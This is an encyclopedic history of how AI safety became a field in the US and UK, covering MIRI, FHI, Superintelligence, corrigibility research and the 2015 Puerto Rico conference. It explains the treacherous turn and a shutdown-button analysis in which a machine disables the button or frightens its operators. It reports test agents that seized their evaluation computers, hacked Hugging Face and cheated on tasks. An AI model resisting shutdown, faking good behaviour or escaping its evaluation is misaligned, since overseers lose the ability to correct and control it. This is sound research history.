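# How the AI safety field was built in the United States and the United Kingdom, from the 2010s to 2026

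## What AI safety means and how the field stood around 2010

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For much of the field's history, people who used the term were mainly concerned with catastrophe from systems that nobody had yet built. Around 2010, two small institutes, one in California and one in Oxford, did most of the work on that danger. Neither belonged to a computer science department. By 2026, the leading AI companies employed safety teams, and the American and British governments had each set up a body to test advanced models.

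### The terms

AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give helpful answers, so it trains the chatbot on users' ratings. If users rate flattery highly, the chatbot learns to flatter them, and the system is misaligned even though its code works as written. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition leaves open whose values count, so a system that does what a terrorist wants is aligned with him, even though it is unsafe for everyone else. Preventing him from obtaining such a system is therefore part of AI safety but not of alignment.

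AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. A well-known example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial inequalities in the software American courts used in decisions on pretrial detention. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the investigation among the things that drew computer scientists to the subject. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to adopt AI systems. It traces safety to the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on human extinction, and ethics to a longer tradition of studying algorithms' effects on society.

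An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition covers some outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a war that kills a tenth of humanity if the survivors can rebuild. The AI version usually involves people losing the ability to switch off a system that is more capable than they are and has goals that conflict with theirs.

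Effective altruism is a movement, begun in Oxford and elsewhere around 2009 to 2011, that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. A follower with a thousand pounds to give might fund malaria nets rather than the local hospital because they expect the nets to save more lives. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might instead fund research on preventing engineered pandemics, because far more people could live in later centuries than are alive now.

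One can hold either view without the other, and many effective altruists give only to global health. Together, the two views give a reason to fund AI safety long before anyone can point to a dangerous machine. If a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, then with eight billion people alive it saves an expected 8,000 lives, and far more if future generations count. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows how to measure whether a grant lowers the risk by one in a million.

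### Wiener, Good and the futurists

The worry is much older than the field. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a December 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He pointed to programs that learned checkers well enough to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that because a machine may work faster than people can follow, they may find out what it is doing too late to stop it. In his example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine he cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put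 into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at all such activities could design better machines than they could. An "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good still supported building one, and opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depended on doing so early.

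Over the next decades, mostly futurists discussed the idea. In a 1993 essay, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which technical progress outruns human understanding, and he acknowledged that it might end in human extinction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it. People debated such forecasts online, first on 1990s mailing lists such as that of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who want to overcome human biological limits through technology), and later on blogs and the forum LessWrong. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the culture of today's field to cybernetics and transhumanism. Outsiders were sceptical. The astronomer Martin Rees, who took human extinction seriously and wrote a book about it, put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared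 belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues find his scepticism perfectly reasonable, since these ideas had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, both came out of this milieu.

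### What counts as AI safety

The AI safety field grew without its members agreeing on what belonged to it, and they still disagree. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) test the simplest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. That includes studies of biased hiring software and of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on how AI could give citizens new forms of political representation, because such research does not aim to reduce harm.

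Many safety researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, and several published definitions come close to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish between the concept people believe they are using and the concept that governs how they apply the word. They find two problems with the second.

One habit that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe is reserving the term "AI safety" for catastrophic harm from future systems. Researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI wrote in 2021 that machine-learning safety meant making the technology more beneficial "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, gave as their first reason for creating it that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. When the term is used this way, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and environmental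 damage get little attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence consists of quotations from papers, websites and mission statements, which show that some prominent people have this habit but not how widespread it is.

The other point of tension is that some writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Their methods suit tests of whether a model works reliably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. But defining the field by those methods would exclude both philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power and a proposal to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

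Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers and policymakers should adopt the simple account and act on it. They argue that it explains existing technical safety research, which consists mostly of experiments on existing models and uses methods with no special tie to disasters. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. They also argue that a community that ranks projects by the harm they are likely to prevent should prevent more harm than one that excludes some harms from the start. They want research on catastrophes and research on other harms presented at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. In response to the fear that work on catastrophes would lose out, they say that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still be chosen on merit,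 though they suspect it has no more merit than other safety work.

The practical argument nearly assumes its conclusion. *What Is AI Safety?* compares two narrow communities with one that already ranks projects by expected harm reduction, so the last naturally does best at reducing harm. Nobody has a reliable way to rank an audit of hiring software against research on a machine that does not exist. Specialists may also get further by sticking to one problem. The argument about explanation is better, and it gets stronger as safety researchers do more work on systems that people already use. But both arguments are about what "AI safety" ought to mean. The people who built the field mostly used the term in the narrower, catastrophic sense, and an account of what they did has to follow their usage.

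*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, which would leave deliberate misuse to security specialists. Lawmakers have been inconsistent too. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety matter, with California's vetoed 2024 bill SB 1047, which dealt mainly with mass casualties and large financial damage. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", meaning that several communities can use the term to work together without agreeing on what it means. This makes it easier to build a coalition, but it also lets the members put off their disagreement.

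### A field or a movement

The political scientist Peter Haas set the standard definition of an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some area. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and tests of valid knowledge, and policymakers turn to them when unsure what to do. The atmospheric scientists who warned about the ozone layer in the 1970s and 1980s are a textbook case. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to AI safety more loosely, requiring only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The difference matters for 2010 because the people in and around the two institutes had plenty of shared values and methods but almost no recognition from outside.

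A movement can have all that and still not be a research field. The two are hard to tell apart because they often contain the same people. But someone who joins a movement has to accept its cause, while researchers in a field will teach, hire and publish a person who doubts the cause, as long as the work meets their shared standards. Five marks help show how far a group has gone from a movement to a field.

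| Mark | What would count | Around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Conferences and journals where specialists judge one another's work | Web forums and the institutes' own reports |
| Jobs | Posts with several kinds of employer | A handful, nearly all at the two institutes |
| Training | Courses, supervisors and fellowships that bring in strangers | Almost none; newcomers taught themselves, largely online |
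| Funders | Several, with different aims | A few private donors |
| Recognised problems | Questions that researchers outside the group accept as worth solving | Essays on how to give a powerful machine good goals, with no agreed list |

The marks of an established field do not all appear at the same time. Dean and colleagues noted in 2021 that AI safety still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the big machine-learning meetings, whereas fairness researchers had turned a workshop into a full conference by 2017. Having its own venues also does not always bring a group closer to the rest of science. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual world, and in doing so may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

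Effective altruists speak openly of "building the field". *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines this as efforts to grow, shape or improve AI safety as an intellectual community. Money also complicates the test, because a single rich donor could pay for conferences, salaries and courses all at once. The result would look like a field, but it might collapse the year the donor lost interest. So it matters who paid for each mark of a field, and whether anyone else was willing to.

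Nine cases follow the growth from there:

1. The first institutes: MIRI, founded in 2000 and later based in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, founded in 2005.
2. The conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, with the open letter and research grants that came out of it.
3. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, California, from 2016.
4. Open Philanthropy, a funder in San Francisco, which began giving to AI safety in 2015.
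5. The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" of 2016 and the safety teams inside companies in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.
6. The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, which came to a head over the open letters of 2023 in both countries.
7. The UK's AI Safety Institute in London and the summit at Bletchley Park, both of November 2023.
8. The think tanks and fellowships in Washington from 2019, and the US institute that the government announced in November 2023.
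9. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme on formal guarantees, from 2024, run from London.

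## The first institutes: MIRI in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer of about 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute changed direction around 2003, after Yudkowsky looked into the problem and decided this assumption was completely wrong.

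Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a system whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. Burden and colleagues describe his design as a machine whose main goal is to become friendlier, and which revises its idea of friendliness as it gains experience. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as an answer to the question of whose values the machine should serve. It should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, but only where their wishes would then agree. If a town asks for a cheap pesticide without knowing that it poisons the river, the machine should do what the townspeople would have wanted if they had known. Yudkowsky never settled how much agreement is enough, and he meant the idea as a philosophy of design rather than a blueprint.

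From about 2006 to 2012, the institute focused mostly on building a community. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. Many appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that staff at the Oxford institute had helped start. The posts led to the forum LessWrong, where many future safety researchers first learned about AI safety. The institute also co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that covered robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. Private donors funded the institute, including the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype.

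Organised research came later. MIRI (2013) dates its first workshop to November 2012, with four participants: Yudkowsky, two Google employees and Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley. The following month, Singularity University, a separate organisation, took over the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. Burden and colleagues date the new name to 2012, but MIRI (2013) announced it on 30 January 2013. In the institute's market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, so the staff chose a bland one, like a university department's. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser, the director in those years, moved the institute from outreach to research and built relationships with AI researchers.

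### Bostrom's institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a university's backing from the start. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote books about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part went to Nick Bostrom for his institute. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, by the journalist Ough (2025), this was enough to pay a few people for three years. The book's history of FHI draws mainly on interviews with former staff.

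Bostrom looked for clever generalists who could work on questions that had no established method. One of his first three researchers was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist whom he knew from the Extropians' mailing list. At first they worked less on AI than on the ethics of human enhancement, on what it would take to copy a human mind into a computer, and on insurance, because an insurer provided some of their funding. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers from asteroids to nuclear war. He and his colleagues turned to AI in earnest in the early 2010s, when the technology began to improve quickly.

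The staff did not have to teach and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in journals. Much of their work happened in conversation, in a room lined with whiteboards. Sandberg compared the institute to a greenhouse: researchers would pick a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract people to it and then let it go. This freedom had a drawback. When staff listed threats to FHI's survival in 2019, one wrote that too much of its research stayed in private documents and so had little effect on anyone else.

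In 2014 FHI and MIRI still did almost all the work on AI safety, and together they spent $1.75 million, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). That estimate covers only people who worked explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines, so it leaves out, for example, computer scientists who studied software verification for other reasons. Roughly half the effort was strategy research at FHI, with a little technical work, and the other half was mathematics at MIRI. MIRI had the field's largest technical programme, but its researchers gave little attention to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning had been transforming the rest of AI since 2012, and companies were about to build their systems with it.

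### The arguments of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had planned a book about catastrophes in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI the next year, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. The book organized arguments for a wider audience, most of which had already appeared in papers by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others.

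Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant planner could care only about the number of paperclips in the world. The thesis contradicts Yudkowsky's early assumption that a clever enough machine would work out the right goals for itself.

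Orthogonality shows at most that a superintelligence could have a bad goal. To argue that most goals would be dangerous, Bostrom relies on instrumental convergence, an idea he developed from work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that proves theorems have different aims, but both do better with more computing power and fail if they are switched off. Omohundro therefore expected many kinds of goal-seeking systems to protect themselves, gather resources, improve their own abilities and resist changes to their goals, even without a survival instinct or any hostility to people.

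Bostrom argues that even a seemingly harmless task can lead to what he calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine does what its instructions literally require but defeats their purpose. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the planet into a paperclip factory. If its owners instead ask it to make exactly one million and then stop, it can never be quite certain that it has counted them correctly. Each recount raises its confidence slightly, and the goal does not limit the resources it can use, so it ends up converting the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. A designer could fix that flaw too, but Bostrom argues that even a trivial task needs many such fixes and that nobody knows when the list is complete.

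The book also argues that people might get only one chance. A system that improved itself quickly could overtake every rival before anyone reacted. A system with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well while it was still weak, since its makers would otherwise correct it. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops pretending.

### Objections and replies

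Many critics doubt that AI would advance so quickly. The economist Robin Hanson, who blogged alongside Yudkowsky, argued in a long exchange with him in 2008 that progress comes from many small improvements spread over many firms, so no single project would get far ahead of everyone else. Christiano made a related forecast in 2018 that world output would double within some four-year period before it ever doubled within one year. If so, people would live with fairly powerful systems for some time before the most dangerous ones arrived, and could learn from the earlier systems' failures.

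Gradual progress gives people time, but they may not use it well. Competing companies can keep going despite growing warnings, and a fix that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. Christiano takes little comfort from gradual progress. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports his view that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

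Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, objected to the picture of one machine with one goal. In a 2019 report he described advanced AI as a collection of services. One service might design a chip and another might test the design, and each would stop when it finished. He argued that companies could automate nearly everything this way, including AI research, without building a machine with long-term goals of its own. Defenders of Bostrom replied that customers would pay for systems that act for them over long periods, and that a system in charge of many services would amount to an agent anyway.

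Commercial AI has mostly developed along the lines Drexler described. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to the rise in 2025 of AI agents that can do hours of programming work. But companies run many such agents on separate tasks, which looks more like Drexler's picture than a lone paperclip maximiser. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems, though he allowed that the technology might change direction again.

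Ben Garfinkel, also at FHI, questioned whether instrumental convergence reveals much about the machines people are likely to build. It is a claim about most of the goals a machine could have, and engineers do not choose among those at random. Garfinkel added that in machine learning a system gets its goals and its abilities from the same training. If a cleaning robot smashed the furniture, its makers would see that it was bad at its job and keep training it until it stopped.

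That objection is serious, because *Superintelligence* often reads as if engineers would first build an intelligence and then insert a goal. The usual answer is that training selects for behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. A system whose goal is to help people will act like one whose goal is to get high scores, as long as the scores reflect how much the system helps. According to Christiano, current training produces models that pursue high scores, and models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

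In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe the agents as cheating on tasks and acquiring resources and internet access. Christiano says the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, and the agents showed it while pursuing a mundane goal. The incident does not show how often such behaviour would persist in systems trained against it, which is Garfinkel's question.

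### Why a shutdown button is hard to design

If a machine has the wrong goal, the natural remedy is to switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of FHI studied that remedy in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system lets its overseers correct it. *Corrigibility* describes a machine that chooses whatever action gives it the highest expected score, or "utility". The machine has a shutdown button, and its designers must decide what score it gets if somebody presses the button.

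To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the machine gets 10 points for finishing its task and loses 1 point for interfering with the button, and there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will press the button.

- **Low utility for shutdown.** The machine gets 0 points for shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. It disables the button.
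- **High utility for shutdown.** The machine gets 20 points for shutting down. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 points. If it makes sure that somebody presses the button, perhaps by frightening the operators, it gets 20 − 1 = 19. It frightens the operators.

Setting the shutdown score at 10 works only while the task is worth exactly 10, and the value of a task changes as circumstances do. Armstrong had therefore proposed a correction that adjusts itself. Let N be the score the machine expects if nobody presses the button, and S the score it expects from shutting down if somebody does. Whenever somebody presses the button, the machine gets a bonus of N − S. If p is the probability of a press, its total expected score is

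(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N.

The probability p has dropped out, so the machine gains nothing by making a button press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, N is the expected score *given that nobody presses the button*, and the machine can influence when that happens. Suppose it can choose between a safe plan that scores 10 points and a gamble that scores 100 points one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, for an expected score of 1. The machine can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the gamble fails. The button then goes unpressed only when the gamble succeeds, so N is 100, and the bonus gives the machine 100 points for the losses too. It therefore chooses the gamble. Burden and colleagues summarise the result as an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. An indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the button working,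 or to give one to any new machine it builds.

The paper showed that several natural proposals fail, but left open whether a solution exists. Its relevance to present systems is uncertain, since developers do not write utility functions into chatbots. Burden and colleagues also observe that humans have general intelligence without obviously maximising a utility function. Researchers in Berkeley later tried another approach, the off-switch game, in which the machine is uncertain about what people want and so has a reason to let them stop it.

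### People, offshoots and Cambridge

Many of FHI's researchers took its concerns into larger organisations. Jan Leike and Christiano spent time at FHI before they helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano later ran safety at the US government's AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Owain Evans worked with two research scholars on a widely used test of whether models' answers are truthful. Katja Grace started AI Impacts with Evans and others to survey experts on when they expect advanced AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a popular book on existential risk, and Boris Johnson quoted him at the United Nations in 2021. FHI also brought in newcomers through a Research Scholars Programme, doctoral scholarships and a summer programme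 for undergraduates.

FHI's most important offshoot in policy was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who had led a small group on the global politics of AI at Yale, set it up inside FHI in 2018. His research agenda of that year covered what AI would soon be able to do, how states and companies would compete over it, and what good institutions for governing it would look like. GovAI's staff surveyed Americans' opinions on AI and designed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to share any extreme profits from AI. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, so it survived when FHI closed in 2024.

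In Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Its researchers work on pandemics and environmental collapse as well as AI. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 with partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley. Its philosophers, historians and computer scientists study both current AI and possible future systems. In 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Leverhulme Centre's director, Stephen Cave, argued that researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its future harms should stop treating each other as rivals.

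Former insiders disagree about the quality of FHI's research. Carla Cremer, once a research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps even harmful. She thought it was a mistake to treat dangers such as AI and pandemics separately and to ignore the institutions and incentives that produce them all. Baum, by contrast, said that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed their public prominence with substantial research.

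### Why Oxford closed the institute

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The university said publicly that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute after such a review. It also recognised FHI's contribution. Bostrom says officials told him the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

Former staff blame the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. In late 2020 the university stopped the institute from hiring and froze its fundraising. Every former employee Ough interviewed for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* believed that such measures were meant to stifle their work. Staff had long complained about the administration. By one count, it took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit could not expand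 a successful COVID-19 forecasting project because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the money offered.

FHI had also made enemies. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once ended up paying for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scholars' programme, resigned in August 2021. His letter, which reached the faculty, praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management, particularly his neglect of relations with the university. These conflicts stemmed from a disagreement over what counts as good work. The philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might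 change the world and had come to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

In January 2023 Bostrom released an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was 23. The email was about blunt ways of speaking. As an example, he gave the claim that Black people are more stupid than white people, said that he thought it true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear it. By his own account, he apologised within a day of sending it. He released the email because he had learned that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, was likely to publish it. In a new apology, he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care can lead to differences in cognitive capacity, and that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres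 and others took this as further evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, and some of Bostrom's own staff disliked the apology. The university suspended and investigated him. In August 2023 it told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted the apology as sincere.

Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part in the closure. Oxford has not contradicted him. The dates partly support that answer, since the hiring freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced. The scandal may still have made the institute harder to rescue. The staff's claim of deliberate obstruction is hard to check, because the head of the faculty declined to comment and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with its public statement. *Asterisk*, which published his article, also receives money from Open Philanthropy. Within four months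 of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an entirely new staff.

### What MIRI does now

MIRI survived, but it has largely given up on the research it was known for. In 2017 its leaders began a new programme that involved more engineering, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made politicians and the public far more willing to discuss extinction, and during 2023 MIRI's leaders decided that an international halt to AI development was a better hope than a technical solution. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to MIRI's strategy update. She thought that MIRI was best at research and should aim it at regulators and company decision-makers.

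MIRI (2025) describes two teams, one for communications and one for governance. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares told Exame that the title is like saying a bus will kill its passengers if it goes over a cliff. He said that a tree might catch the bus, but that the sensible thing is to stop it before arguing about the odds. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. The governance team has drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six of its papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine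 Learning.

Donors have supported the change of course. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that a fundraiser with a $6 million goal raised $3.4 million, and that MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's gift is nearly six times what MIRI and FHI together spent on AI safety in 2014.

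## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference, open letter and first research grants

*Superintelligence* described dangers that computer scientists might create, but in 2014 few computer scientists had much contact with MIRI or FHI. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought computer scientists together with people from both organisations. Within days, leading researchers from universities and companies had signed an open letter on keeping AI beneficial. By July a grant programme had chosen 37 teams to work on the problem.

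The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer group based in Boston, organised the conference. Five people had founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, who also gave money to MIRI and FHI. Tallinn paid for the whole conference, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). None of the founders was an established AI researcher, so they needed the support of people who were.

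### The closed meeting

FLI put nine AI researchers on its eleven-member scientific organising committee. They included the research directors of Google and Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, were members. Nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the committee, although FHI later listed itself as an organiser and as author of the technical agenda (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015).

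The 79 participants came from a wider range of organizations. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and Google's chief lawyer. The academics included Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg came from FHI, and Yudkowsky and Soares from MIRI.

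FLI said it wanted candid discussion, so it admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. A professor could take superintelligence seriously, or call it nonsense, without being quoted in a newspaper. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) also introduced the subject gradually. The first full day ended with a session on jobs and the economy. The next morning, speakers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to leave questions about machines' goals until later. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at four that afternoon, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

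Mainstream researchers had discussed the subject before. Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft led an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009, but it did not result in a grant programme or a public appeal with thousands of signatures.

### What the letter asked for

*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported more than 70 signatories to the letter on 11 January. By the end of the year there were about 8,600, including Yudkowsky and the best-known researchers in deep learning, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

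The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only four paragraphs long, and much of it praises AI. It says that the potential benefits are huge, mentions "potential pitfalls", and recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". It does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "superintelligence". Signing it therefore committed a researcher to very little. LeCun later became a prominent critic of warnings about extinction, while Hinton and Bengio began to issue them.

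The details were in a longer document with the same title, which the letter's signatories endorsed as a set of examples. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with the near future. They wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take over, and lawyers to work out who is liable for a self-driving car. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths in America each year, they wrote, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also wanted research on privacy and on whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. For computer scientists they listed four problems:

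- **Verification:** how to prove that a system has certain formal properties.
- **Validity:** how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted.
- **Security:** how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** how people can correct a system after it has started to operate.

The difference between the first two explains why a proof of safety may not be enough. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The theorem can be correct and the system can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. A proof that a car always stops in time does not apply on ice if it assumes a dry road. Russell and Norvig's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which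 dumps its dirt on the floor so that it can clean it up again. Asking for a clean floor would fix that, but no proof can establish that a requirement captures everything people want, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition.

In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues applied the same problems to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself. It would need assurance that its successor is reliable, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from establishing the reliability of a similar one in the obvious way. The section on control discussed MIRI's work on corrigibility.

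The document justified this work by comparing it to home insurance. People insure a house without believing that it will burn down, and a modest research budget likewise needs only a "non-negligible" chance that such machines will arrive. People who put the chance at 2 per cent and people who put it at 90 could therefore both sign. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an insurer pays out after a fire, whereas research on a machine that nobody has designed may turn out to be useless. It also doesn't show how big the budget should be. But most of the short-term projects were worth doing even if superintelligence never came, so the sceptics had little to lose.

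The letter was mildly worded, but some people read it more strongly. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said it addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". Musk drew a similar conclusion: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". On 15 January he pledged $10 million to FLI for research.

### Where the money went

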